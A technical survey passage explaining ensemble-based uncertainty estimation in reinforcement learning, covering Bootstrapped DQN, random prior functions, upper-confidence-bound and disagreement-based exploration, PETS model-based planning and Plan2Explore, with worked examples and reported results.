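Ensembles were used in reinforcement learning before the main paper on deep ensembles appeared. In February 2016, *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell et al., 2016) trained a group of Q-functions to guide exploration. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell released the deep ensembles paper that December, and Pritzel and Blundell had worked on both. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (Chen, Sidor et al., 2017) then used the measure of disagreement from deep ensembles to reward agents for exploring.

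These methods use disagreement among the heads or ensemble members to estimate how uncertain the agent is about an action's long-run value. An action they disagree about may be worth trying.

### Ten heads, one followed per episode

Deep Q-networks usually explored using the epsilon-greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action otherwise. The random actions don't favor situations the agent knows little about. Osband and colleagues replaced them with a version of Thompson sampling, a 1933 rule for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The agent draws one plausible set of beliefs at random and acts as if it were true, so it tries options that might be good and ignores those that are clearly bad.

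Their agent, Bootstrapped DQN, works as follows.

1. One network has a shared trunk, which processes the game screen, and ten heads. Each head is a separate Q-function with its own random starting weights.
2. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one head at random.
3. It takes that head's preferred action at every step until the episode ends.
4. It stores each transition in memory with a mask of ten zeros and ones, which determines which heads may learn from it.
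5. Each head trains towards its own temporal-difference target.

For head $k$, the target is

$$y_k = r + \gamma\, Q_k^-\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')\big)$$

where $Q_k^-$ is an older copy of the same head, refreshed every 10,000 steps. The current head chooses the next action and the older copy estimates its value. This rule, called double DQN, reduces the overestimation that comes from using one set of estimates for both jobs.

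When each head trains towards its own target, disagreement about one state carries back to the states that lead to it. Suppose an action leads from state 1 to state 2 without a reward, and three heads estimate the value of state 2 as 8, 10 and 12. With $\gamma=0.9$, their targets for state 1 are 7.2, 9 and 10.8, so the heads still disagree about state 1. If all three trained towards the average target of 9, that disagreement would vanish, although the agent had learned nothing new about state 2.

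The shared trunk keeps the extra computation small. Osband and colleagues report that the agent ran less than 20% slower than an ordinary deep Q-network on the same hardware. But because the heads use the same features, they vary less than the independently trained members of a deep ensemble.

### Why the agent keeps to one head

To test exploration on its own, the researchers used a row of $N$ states. The agent starts in the second state from the left and can move left or right. The left end has a small, easily found reward, and the right end has a much larger one. Each episode lasts $N+9$ steps, and the best possible total reward is 10.

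Suppose reaching the large reward takes 20 moves to the right, and half the heads prefer going right in each unfamiliar state. An agent that draws a new head at every step has about one chance in a million ($2^{-20}$) of making all 20 moves. Keeping the same head avoids changes of direction caused by switching heads, but a head with random preferences is just as unlikely to prefer going right in all 20 states.

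With temporal-difference learning, the agent doesn't need such luck. Suppose the agent has reached state 10 but has never gone right from there, and one head values that untried move at 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, training gives this head a value of 1.8 for going right from state 9, 1.62 from state 8, and eventually 0.86 from state 2. If the head values the easy reward at 0.1, the agent will walk to state 10 and try the new move whenever it follows this head. If the move doesn't reach a new state, the estimate falls. If it does, the agent again needs only one optimistic head to try going right from there.

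Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, because the agent takes several steps that bring neither reward nor information in order to reach a place where it can learn something. For any method without this ability, they give a conservative lower bound on the expected number of episodes needed to learn the chain:

$$99 + 2^{N-11}$$

They counted a chain as learned after 100 episodes with the best possible reward. The power of two is the number of episodes up to the first success, and the 99 accounts for the remaining successes. The bound is 611 episodes for 20 states and 2,147 for 22, which is more than the 2,000 episodes they allowed. For 50 states it is about 550 billion.

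Only Bootstrapped DQN coped well with long chains. Two of the agents that failed had the same ten-head architecture, but one drew a new head at every step and the other took a majority vote of the heads. The advantage therefore came from how the agent used its uncertainty estimate as well as from having one.

In a harder version, moving right succeeded only half the time. Bootstrapped DQN, working from pixel-like features, did about as well there as a posterior-sampling algorithm that received an exact table of the states. These problems are small and were built to require deep exploration, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often practical tasks need it.

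### Results on Atari games

The researchers then ran Bootstrapped DQN on 49 Atari games that had not been chosen to favour it. On average, it reached human performance about 30% faster than a deep Q-network, but the effect on final performance was smaller. In the published table of each agent's best evaluation score, Bootstrapped DQN beats the researchers' own double DQN on 24 games, loses on 24 and ties on one.

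Another comparison measured the reward collected during the first 20 million frames of 14 games, on a normalised scale.

| Agent | Average over 14 games |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, from earlier work | 0.29 |
| Best exploration method from the same earlier work | 0.37 |
| Deep Q-network, own implementation | 0.35 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 0.41 |
| Bootstrapped DQN without gradient rescaling | 0.62 |

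The standard version scored 0.41, compared with 0.35 for the researchers' own baseline. All ten heads send gradients into the trunk, which speeds up its training, so the standard version divides these gradients by ten. The 0.62 quoted in the paper's main text comes from a version without this division, which learned faster at first but sometimes settled on a worse policy. Some of the gain from 0.41 to 0.62 may therefore be unrelated to exploration.

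Bootstrapped DQN fell short of human performance on most of the games where the deep Q-network did. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very few rewards, it found the first key after 20 million frames, while the deep Q-network had found no reward after 200 million. But Bootstrapped DQN did not learn properly from this experience, and its best score was 100, compared with 4,753 for a human player.

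Resampling made little difference to the method, even though it is named after the resampling bootstrap. The researchers varied the probability that a head could learn from a given episode. Every setting beat the deep Q-network by a similar margin, including the one in which all heads saw all the data. They used that setting for the main Atari experiments because it needed less computation. The agent in those experiments was therefore an ensemble whose members had different starting weights but trained on the same data, much like later deep ensembles except that its heads shared a trunk.

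This was surprising because resampling had been essential for useful uncertainty estimates in their own test on noisy regression data. Osband and colleagues suggest several explanations. Each head trains towards its own targets, so small initial differences between heads can grow. Deep networks with different starting weights also generalise differently. Finally, the Atari games are deterministic, so a single observation of a transition shows the correct outcome, and there is no noise for resampling to represent. If the last explanation is right, resampling could still matter in noisy environments.

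### The 2018 criticism of common uncertainty estimates

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that several popular estimates of uncertainty can badly mislead an exploring agent. They began with Monte Carlo dropout, proving that duplicating a dataset does not change the distribution of predictions. An agent using dropout would therefore have the same uncertainty estimate whether it had seen a result once or a thousand times.

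A simple case shows the size of the problem. To estimate an average, take a linear model with 100 units and keep each unit with probability 0.5. Apart from the effect of regularisation, Osband and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the predictions is always

$$\sigma = \mu\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean prediction, $d$ the number of units and $p$ the probability of keeping each one. Here it is a tenth of the mean, whether the estimate rests on ten observations or ten million. An agent that relies on such predictions to choose between two slot machines will keep playing the worse one at a constant rate, however long it plays.

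Their second objection concerns methods that represent the value of a state by a probability distribution and fit it to a temporal-difference target by squared error. Let the current estimate $X$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let the target $Y$ have mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$. If the method treats them as independent, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big] = (\mu-\mu_Y)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_Y^2$$

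The loss is lowest when $\mu=\mu_Y$ and $\sigma=0$, so the estimate matches the target's mean but has no uncertainty. If one state leads to another without reward or discounting, their values are equal and should be equally uncertain, but this loss makes the first value look certain. Bootstrapped DQN avoids this error because each head propagates its own value estimate back through its own targets.

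The third objection applies to Bootstrapped DQN itself. If an agent has seen only zero rewards, resampling its data produces only zero rewards too. Every head can then fit the data by predicting zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. If they do, the heads agree and none predicts a reward, so the agent has no reason to explore.

Osband and colleagues illustrated this with 11 points spread evenly from $x=-1$ to $x=1$. The label was 5 at $x=1$ and 0 everywhere else. A plain ensemble showed almost no uncertainty, even far from the data. Resampling helped for large positive $x$, because about 35% of ordinary resamples leave out the point labeled 5. Uncertainty stayed close to zero for large negative $x$, where the nearby labels were all 0.

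Deep ensembles do not always collapse in this way, because members can keep some of their random starting differences. But the size of those differences depends on the starting weights, and Osband and colleagues wanted to set the amount of initial uncertainty separately.

### Random prior functions

Their remedy adds a second network to each member. This network, the random prior function $p_k$, gets random weights and never trains. The member's prediction is the sum

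$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

where $f_k$ is the trainable network and $\beta$ sets the strength of the prior. The algorithm has four steps for each member.

1. Give the trainable network its random starting weights.
2. Make a noisy or resampled version of the data.
3. Draw a random prior network and fix it.
4. Train $f_k$ so that the sum fits the data.

Where there are plenty of data, $f_k$ learns to cancel the prior's contribution, so the members agree. Their predictions differ where there are no data, because $f_k$ isn't trained to cancel the prior there. For a Q-function, the sum of $f_k$ and the prior also supplies the temporal-difference target, so these differences can spread back to earlier states. The agent still follows one member for a whole episode.

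The random prior gives the agent a reason to explore even when every reward so far has been zero. Suppose an unvisited state has two actions and the prior gives each a random value from a standard Gaussian. The larger of the two is about 0.56 on average, so a typical ensemble member assigns the state a positive value. Q-learning's maximum over actions causes harmful overestimation elsewhere, but it helps here by making unknown states attractive.

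For linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the method is exact. Let the noise variance be $\sigma^2$ and the prior variance $\lambda$. Draw prior weights $\tilde\theta$ and add fresh noise to each label to get $\tilde y_i$. Then

$$\tilde\theta + \arg\min_\theta \left[\sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - (f_{\tilde\theta}+f_\theta)(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\|\theta\|^2\right]$$

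is a sample from the true Bayesian posterior. Estimating a single unknown number is enough to check this. With $\sigma^2=\lambda=1$ and a prior centred on zero, the solution after $n$ observations is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\tilde\theta + \sum_i \tilde y_i}{n+1}$$

The numerator contains $n+1$ independent random draws of variance 1, so the variance of $\hat\theta$ is $(n+1)/(n+1)^2 = 1/(n+1)$, the same as the posterior variance. After nine observations it is 0.1. If the method used the random prior but added no noise to the labels, the variance would be only 0.01. Without the prior, the method would give no estimate before the first observation. The method therefore needs both kinds of randomness, at least when the outcomes are noisy.

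The proof does not cover deep networks, and Osband and colleagues describe the linear result as a sanity check. In their deep reinforcement learning experiments, they replaced the added noise with a simple form of resampling, in which each member had a 50% chance of learning from each transition.

The first experiment used a harder chain, now commonly called deep sea. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid and falls one row per step while moving left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, and the only positive reward, 1, is at the far right. The action that moves the agent right varies at random from cell to cell. Only one of the $2^N$ possible action sequences reaches the reward, and it earns a total return of 0.99. Every other sequence earns zero or less, so the agent appears to do best by never going right.

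Osband and colleagues compared three ensembles of 20 members on grids of $N$ rows, with $N$ up to 60. The first had no prior. The second penalised weights for moving away from their random starting values, much as in the anchored ensembles described earlier. The third had random prior functions. All three beat the epsilon-greedy agent, but only the third solved the large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$, so going from 30 rows to 60 multiplied it by about eight. The same change would multiply the learning time of random exploration by about a billion.

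The results of the second and third ensembles differ even though the two methods are equivalent in a linear model. The researchers suggest that a penalty on a large network's many weights may have little control over its output, while a prior function acts on the output directly. The prior function also lets practitioners choose starting weights that suit training without changing the agent's initial uncertainty.

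The second experiment was a version of cartpole, in which the agent moves a cart to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. The agent received a penalty of 0.1 for moving and a reward only when the pole was upright, almost still and near the centre. Only the ensemble with random priors ever earned a positive total reward. The other agents tested were an epsilon-greedy agent, an ensemble without priors and D4PG, then a leading method for continuous control.

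The prior's strength $\beta$ needs tuning. The cartpole agent soon learned to stay still and earned no reward when the prior was weak, while a strong prior meant it needed much longer to unlearn rewards that the prior wrongly predicted. The prior was also critical for exploration on Montezuma's Revenge, though the evidence is a set of learning curves averaged over only three seeds.

### Exploring by an upper confidence bound

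Choosing one head at random is only one way to use an ensemble. Chen and colleagues instead combined all ten heads at every step. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the mean of their estimates and $\sigma(s,a)$ the standard deviation. Their agent takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound:

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\mu(s,a) + \lambda\,\sigma(s,a)\big]$$

They set $\lambda=0.1$ for all games. Suppose one action has a mean of 5.00 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 4.95 and a standard deviation of 2. Their bounds are 5.10 and 5.15, so the agent tries the second. If the heads' estimates for the second action then converge to 4.95, its bound falls and the agent goes back to the first.

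The rule comes from work on bandits, problems in which each choice brings an immediate payoff and has no later consequences. There, the bound can be guaranteed to exceed the true value with high probability. The spread of ten neural networks provides no such guarantee, but it can still reflect uncertainty about distant rewards because each head has its own temporal-difference target.

Chen and colleagues trained their agents for 40 million frames on 49 Atari games, with two runs per game. They included an agent that followed a majority vote of the heads, to separate the benefit of combining heads from that of the exploration bonus. The table gives the highest average score over 100 consecutive episodes for five of the games.

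| Game | Bootstrapped DQN | Double DQN | Majority vote | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 9,811 | 23,563 | 30,004 | 59,862 |
| Kangaroo | 8,186 | 7,787 | 8,174 | 14,196 |
| Seaquest | 9,321 | 18,056 | 20,459 | 24,002 |
| Zaxxon | 592 | 8,903 | 3,901 | 3,695 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The upper confidence bound was the best of the four methods on 30 of the 49 games and beat majority voting on 35. Voting beat both Bootstrapped DQN and double DQN on a majority of games, so part of the improvement over Bootstrapped DQN came from averaging out the mistakes of individual heads. With two runs per game, the count across games is more reliable than the result for any single game.

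The method helped least on the games that most needed exploration. Of the five games with sparse rewards, it scored best on two, the same number as majority voting. It scored almost nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where an earlier agent that received a bonus for rarely visited states had scored 142.5 after training on five times as many frames. None of the ensembles in this comparison had random priors, and their failure is what one would expect from the 2018 criticism when an agent has seen hardly any rewards.

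Osband and colleagues tested an upper confidence bound on deep sea, but they based it on visit counts for each state instead of an ensemble's spread. It did much worse than random priors, even with exact counts and a tuned bonus. They suspect that such methods are inefficient at passing uncertainty back over many steps. Their result does not settle whether a bound computed from an ensemble with random priors would also fail.

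Chen and colleagues' second bonus came from deep ensembles. They converted each head's values into action probabilities with a softmax, measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mean distribution, and added it to the reward. This divergence is the mutual information used for classifiers, applied to the heads' preferences between actions. The bonus improved learning on some games, including Enduro and Seaquest, but gave no consistent benefit across all of them, and the best softmax temperature varied from game to game.

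### Members that represent returns differently

An ensemble needs enough variety to recognise unfamiliar states, and large ensembles take a lot of compute to train. In *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023) sought variety by having members represent their predictions in different forms. Each member predicts a probability distribution over the sum of future rewards, whereas an ordinary Q-function predicts only the average.

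A single distribution of this kind mainly describes aleatoric uncertainty, but disagreement between several of them can still indicate epistemic uncertainty.

No network can represent every possible distribution, so each method projects its target onto a simpler family. A categorical model fixes a grid of values and learns their probabilities. On a grid of whole numbers, it represents a return of 2.3 as a 70% chance of 2 and a 30% chance of 3. A quantile model instead learns where to place the values, each of which has the same fixed probability. Both can fit familiar data well, but they tend to extrapolate differently. Zanger and colleagues combined the two in an agent called PE-DQN.

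Unlike the heads of Bootstrapped DQN, the members of PE-DQN all train towards a target computed from their combined prediction. As the earlier example of three heads showed, members with a common target can agree on a value simply because they copied the same guess. To make up for this, the agent learns a separate bonus $b$:

$$b(s,a) = w(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(s',a')\big]$$

Here $w$ is the members' average disagreement, measured by how far probability must move to turn one member's distribution into another's. The bonus is like a Q-function whose reward is disagreement. If the members disagree by 1 in a state five steps ahead and agree everywhere on the way, then with $\gamma=0.9$ the bonus now is $0.9^5\approx0.59$. The agent adds a multiple of this bonus to its mean estimate and picks the action with the highest total.

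PE-DQN used four models, while the ensemble baselines, including Bootstrapped DQN with random priors, used 20. PE-DQN's largest advantage on the behaviour suite, a collection of 468 small environments, was in exploration. On deep sea grids with up to 100 rows, it roughly halved the median number of unrewarded episodes within a limit of 10,000. In a maze from VizDoom, a benchmark based on a first-person video game, it was the only agent to find the goal in all ten runs of all three versions.

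Two further tests on deep sea help explain these results. Performance dropped clearly when all members were categorical or all were quantile models, so the mixture of types mattered. It also dropped when the members trained independently and the agent used their disagreement directly, without the learned bonus. Separate targets are therefore not always better, at least with so few members and an optimistic rule for choosing actions. A drawback of mixing types is that some disagreement can remain even with unlimited data, because their approximation errors differ. Zanger and colleagues show that finer representations reduce this remaining disagreement.

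### Predicting an ensemble's variance with one model

If theory can say how much an ensemble would disagree, there may be no need to train one. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, start from the theory of infinitely wide networks described earlier. With suitable random starting functions, similar to random priors, the variance of an infinite ensemble at an input $x$ is

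$$k(x,x) - k(x,X)K^{-1}k(X,x)$$

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula for wide networks, and the kernel $k$ here measures how similar two inputs are. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is how much the data reduce it.

If there is a single training example and every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, an input whose similarity to the example is 0.8 has a variance of $1-0.8^2=0.36$. The variance is 0 at the example and 1 at an input with no similarity to it.

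Computing $K^{-1}$ is impractical for large datasets, but ordinary training can replace the matrix inversion. The second term is what one wide network would predict at $x$ if its training labels were the similarities $k(X,x)$ and its starting function were zero.

These labels depend on $x$, so every new input would need a separate network. To avoid this, Zanger and colleagues give the network a second input, the context $c$, and train it on similarities to many different contexts. To find the uncertainty at $x$, they set $c=x$ and subtract the prediction from $k(x,x)$. The result is approximate because the network has to generalise to contexts it has not seen. However, unlabelled examples, which an ordinary ensemble cannot easily use, can serve as contexts, so the estimate can improve where a user expects to need it.

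The method was tested on telling apart image datasets, such as handwritten digits and clothing, and on exploration in VizDoom with sparse rewards. In the reported results, it was competitive with finite deep ensembles, and sometimes better, while using less computation.

This variance is easiest to interpret in supervised learning, where labels come from outside the model. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, extended the theory to networks that train on temporal-difference targets. Their single-model method begins with a fixed random network $g$ and treats it as if it were a true Q-function. The rewards that would make it true are

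$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')$$

A second network, $u$, trains on these artificial rewards by temporal-difference learning. It recovers $g$ if the data cover everything the policy will do. Otherwise, $u$ and $g$ differ, and the squared difference is the measure of uncertainty.

For example, suppose a recorded action leads from state 1 to state 2, where the policy takes an action that is missing from the data. Let $g$ be 2 for the first action and 3 for the second, let $u$ start at 0.5 for the missing action, and let $\gamma=0.9$. The artificial reward for the first action is $2-0.9\times3=-0.7$, so $u$ learns $-0.7+0.9\times0.5=-0.25$. The gap from $g$ is 2.25, which is 0.9 times the gap of 2.5 at the missing action, so the uncertainty propagates back one step, as it does in Bootstrapped DQN.

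Random network distillation, an older method, trains $u$ to copy $g$ directly. The two would match at the first action, because that action is in the data, so the method would not capture the uncertainty one step later.

Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared gap equals the variance of an ensemble of Q-functions. The actual rewards affect the ensemble's mean but not its variance, just as labels cancel in the supervised case. Real networks have finite width, so the researchers compared the method with ensembles in practice.

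Their test measured value uncertainty in a fixed dataset, without exploration. In a grid world, an agent had to open a door of a given colour. The recorded data came from a policy that was otherwise expert but always failed in certain situations, such as when the door was on the north wall. Before each task, the agent could reject some colours, and it then received a task with one of the remaining colours. A good uncertainty estimate would lead it to reject the tasks it had not learned to complete from the data. The table gives average returns.

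| Method | Grid size 5 | Grid size 8 | Grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 with random priors | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 with random priors | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 with random priors | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Single model with artificial rewards | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

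The single model roughly matched a 35-member ensemble, and its lead on the largest grid was within the margin of error. Random network distillation did worse than rejecting colours at random. Most of the situations were in the data, so the method could not detect that the recorded policy handled some of them badly. A modified version that added random priors and passed its uncertainty back through time did much better, with a return of 5.64 on the largest grid.

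Ensemble size also mattered more here than for image classifiers, where five members gave most of the benefit. On the largest grid, going from 3 members to 15 raised the return by 1.45, and another 20 members added 0.44.

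## Ensembles of learned dynamics models

The members of a value ensemble train towards targets that include their own estimates, so those estimates can agree without supporting data. A dynamics model avoids this problem because it trains on observed next states. Each recorded transition is an ordinary regression example, with the current state and action $(s,a)$ as the input and the next state $s'$ as the label, so the 2017 method applies almost unchanged.

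In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) add that a dynamics model learns from every transition, even when rewards are rare. They also note that ensembles had a better record of estimating uncertainty in supervised learning than for value functions.

Using a learned dynamics model still differs from supervised learning in two ways. A planner or policy chooses the states and actions from which the model predicts, and it favours those with a high predicted reward, including some where the prediction is too high. The model also takes its own predictions as inputs when it predicts more than one step ahead, so an error in the first step affects every later prediction.

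### PETS

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. For each component of the state, such as a joint angle or a velocity, each of the five ensemble members outputs a mean and a variance for the change in that component rather than its new value. The members train on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, as in the 2017 method. They take angles as sines and cosines so that 359° and 1° have similar inputs.

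Unlike the 2017 method, PETS uses the resampling bootstrap. The experiments don't compare this with giving every member all the data.

Chua and colleagues noticed that the variance output sometimes collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity on unfamiliar states, which could disrupt planning. They therefore kept it between the lowest and highest values it had reached on the training data. This makes planning more stable, but it means that only disagreement between the members, not the variance output, can show that a new state is harder to predict than any in the training data.

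PETS has no policy network. It plans afresh at every step:

1. The agent acts at random for one trial and records the transitions.
2. The five members train on resamples of all the data so far.
3. The planner draws many candidate sequences of future actions.
4. It simulates each sequence with 20 particles, which are imagined copies of the current state, and scores the sequence by the particles' average total reward.
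5. It draws new candidates that resemble the best ones, and repeats this several times.
6. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real next state and plans again.
7. After the trial, the members train again with the new data.

Steps 3 to 5 use the cross-entropy method, a general search technique. Chua and colleagues tested it by planning with the real simulator instead of a learned model. On a running task, the cross-entropy method earned much more reward than random search when each tried 2,500 candidate sequences.

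### How particles carry uncertainty forward

PETS moves a particle one step by picking an ensemble member and drawing the next state from that member's Gaussian. The next step starts from that state. Chua and colleagues tested two versions. TS∞ uses the same member for a particle's whole trajectory, while TS1 draws a new member at every step.

Suppose two members predict how far a robot moves per step. Member A predicts 3 and member B predicts 1, with no noise. The particles start at 0, and the table shows where they are after two steps.

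| | Final positions | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same member throughout | 6 (half), 2 (half) | 4 | 4 |
| New member each step | 6 (a quarter), 4 (half), 2 (a quarter) | 4 | 2 |

A's high predictions and B's low ones can cancel out when a particle switches between members, but the difference adds up at every step if the particle keeps the same member. In this example, the standard deviation after $T$ steps is $T$ with a fixed member and $\sqrt{T}$ with a changing one, or 25 and 5 after 25 steps. The growth is less regular with real predictions because they depend on the state.

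Keeping the same ensemble member for a whole predicted trajectory matches the usual meaning of epistemic uncertainty more closely than switching members between steps. The laws of motion don't change between steps, so a member that overestimates the robot's speed now will probably overestimate it later too. Bootstrapped DQN also keeps one member for a whole episode, but to act consistently rather than to predict.

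Keeping the same member for each particle also lets the planner separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose each step adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5. After two steps, each member's particles have a variance of 1 around their own average, which is the aleatoric part. The averages are still 6 and 2, and their variance of 4 is the epistemic part. If the members change between steps, the total variance is 3, and the planner can't recover the split by grouping particles by member.

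In PETS, both kinds of uncertainty affect the choice of action only through the average predicted return, with no separate bonus or penalty for either. Suppose one of the five ensemble members wrongly predicts a return of 10 for a risky plan, the other four predict 0, and all five predict 4 for a safe plan. A planner with only the mistaken network would choose the risky plan. PETS chooses the safe plan because its average is 4, while the risky plan's is 2.

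Averaging offers less protection when several members make the same mistake. If three of the five predict a return of 10 and the other two predict 0, the risky plan averages 6 and the planner chooses it. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) instead scores each plan by the average return of the worst half of its particles. With four particles per member, the worst ten include eight with a return of 0 and two with a return of 10, so the risky plan scores 2 and the planner rejects it.

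Zhang and colleagues trained the ensemble on variations of a task, then moved the agent to an unfamiliar one, such as a cart with a longer pole or a running robot with a different disabled joint. Their cautious agents earned more reward and had fewer catastrophic failures than the alternatives they tested. One variant predicted the probability of catastrophe directly instead of relying on low rewards.

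Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that PETS lets both aleatoric noise and disagreement between ensemble members move the particles. They argue that, over many steps, outside disturbances can inflate the variance enough to harm control. Their method filters out the aleatoric part during planning. On a real robot arm, it achieved more than twice the average return of related model-based methods. It also adds a form of dropout and a loss on two-step predictions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter.

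### What the PETS experiments found

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, both reaching and pushing with a seven-jointed robot arm, and running with half-cheetah, a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. The cart task has 4 state variables and 1 action variable, while half-cheetah has 17 and 6.

The baselines included three algorithms that learn without a dynamics model: Soft Actor-Critic, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and DDPG. Other baselines used a single neural network or a Gaussian process as the dynamics model. PETS reached PPO's final performance in fewer than 100 trials on every task. On half-cheetah, it needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than PPO. A Gaussian process did slightly better on the cart, but its computation grew too quickly for the other tasks.

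The learning curves plot the highest reward so far, averaged over ten runs, so they show how soon each method first did well but not whether its performance later fell. PETS saves interaction with the environment but not computation, because it simulates many action sequences before each move.

Much of the advantage over PPO could come from having a dynamics model at all. The ablations are better evidence of the ensemble's effect. They compare models with and without a variance output, each using either one network or five, and the table ranks the four combinations overall.

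| | No variance output | Variance output |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 4th | 2nd |
| Five networks | 3rd | 1st |

The comparison in the right-hand column isolates the effect of using an ensemble, since both models learn a variance and differ only in the number of networks. The full ensemble did best on every task except the cart. However, one network with a variance output ranked above five networks without one, much as it did on the Boston housing data in the 2017 paper. Models with a variance output also did better in experiments that added noise to the robot's actions.

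This ablation doesn't show why the ensemble helped, because five networks give a better average prediction as well as a measure of disagreement. Chua and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered much more than how uncertainty was propagated through the plan, even though one alternative propagated only the mean prediction. Part of the ensemble's benefit may therefore have come from more accurate predictions.

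Planning with particles helped with long horizons. As the particles spread out, their average reward depends less on the later actions, so the planner gives little weight to outcomes the model can't predict. With a model that doesn't represent uncertainty, the planner still relies on the predictions as their errors build up, and this performed poorly on half-cheetah when the planning horizon was too long.

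### Disagreement as a reward for exploration

Chua and colleagues suggested using epistemic uncertainty to direct exploration but left this for later work. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) used this uncertainty as the agent's reward. Earlier curious agents were rewarded for prediction error, which works badly when outcomes are random. If an action leads to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, the best single prediction is 0.5. Its squared error is 0.25 however often the agent tries the action, so the reward never disappears.

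Pathak and colleagues instead trained five dynamics models and rewarded the variance of their predictions:

$$r^{\text{explore}}(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\mu_m(s,a)-\mu_*(s,a)\big\|^2$$

This is the second term of the mixture variance, the variance of the means. The models minimize squared error and do not output a variance, so the first term is absent. With enough data, every model in the coin-flip example predicts 0.5, so the reward falls to zero even though the outcome is still random.

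They first tested this with handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough training, the reward for disagreement was close to zero for both, but the reward for prediction error stayed higher for the 1s.

A maze experiment tested the same problem with an agent. In one version, a television on the wall showed a random picture whenever the agent changed the channel. The two rewards worked about equally well without the television, but disagreement worked better with it. Disagreement also did better on Atari games in which the agent's previous action repeated at random. On ordinary, nearly deterministic Atari games, it matched or slightly beat earlier methods in most cases. Disagreement between the outputs of a dropout network did less well than ensemble disagreement on the games with repeated actions.

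A second advantage of this reward is that the agent can train its policy on it directly by gradient ascent. Disagreement depends only on the models and the proposed action, so the agent can compute how a small change in the action would change the reward. It can't do this with prediction error, which depends on the real next state that the agent learns only after acting. Pathak and colleagues used gradient ascent on disagreement to train a real robot arm, which learned to touch and grasp objects in fewer than 1,000 interactions. On objects it had not seen before, about 67% of its actions made contact, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent that sought prediction error.

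The gap between 67% and 1% overstates the effect of disagreement, because the prediction-error agent used a slower, general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. In simulation, gradient training was about ten times faster than that algorithm, so much of the gap may come from the training method.

An ensemble also needs more parameters than a single model. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the dynamics models in its own comparison had 26.47 million parameters for the disagreement method and 2.65 million for methods with a single model.

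### Planning to reach unfamiliar states

An agent that learns from past exploration rewards tends to return to places that used to be new. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, a method for training an agent to seek places it expects to be new. The method first learns a world model, which compresses camera images into a short list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how that state changes. Five small networks then each predict a compressed version of the next image. The exploration policy trains inside the world model, using disagreement among these predictions as its reward, so the agent doesn't need to visit the states it imagines.

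The formula is the same variance of the means but divides by $M-1$. The five networks add little computation because they share one world model.

Sekar and colleagues derived this reward from information gain, the amount that the next observation is expected to reveal about the correct model. Information gain is the mutual information from the entropy split, applied to predictions of the next image. Each network represents its prediction as a Gaussian with the same fixed variance, so the aleatoric part is constant. Maximising information gain then means maximising the entropy of the mixture, which is highest when the networks' means are far apart. That entropy has no convenient formula, so the agent uses the variance of the means instead.

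Variance is only an approximate substitute for information gain. Mutual information has an upper limit, so the information gain levels off once the Gaussians no longer overlap, whereas the variance keeps growing as their means move apart. Maximising variance may therefore lead an agent to a few very large disagreements rather than many moderate ones from which it would learn more.

Plan2Explore controlled simulated robots from images alone in 20 tasks. It explored without a task reward, then received a reward function, such as one for walking or standing. It trained a policy for that task inside its world model, without further interaction with the environment. It outperformed earlier unsupervised methods and nearly matched Dreamer, a similar agent that had received the task reward throughout. Its performance curves average only three random seeds.

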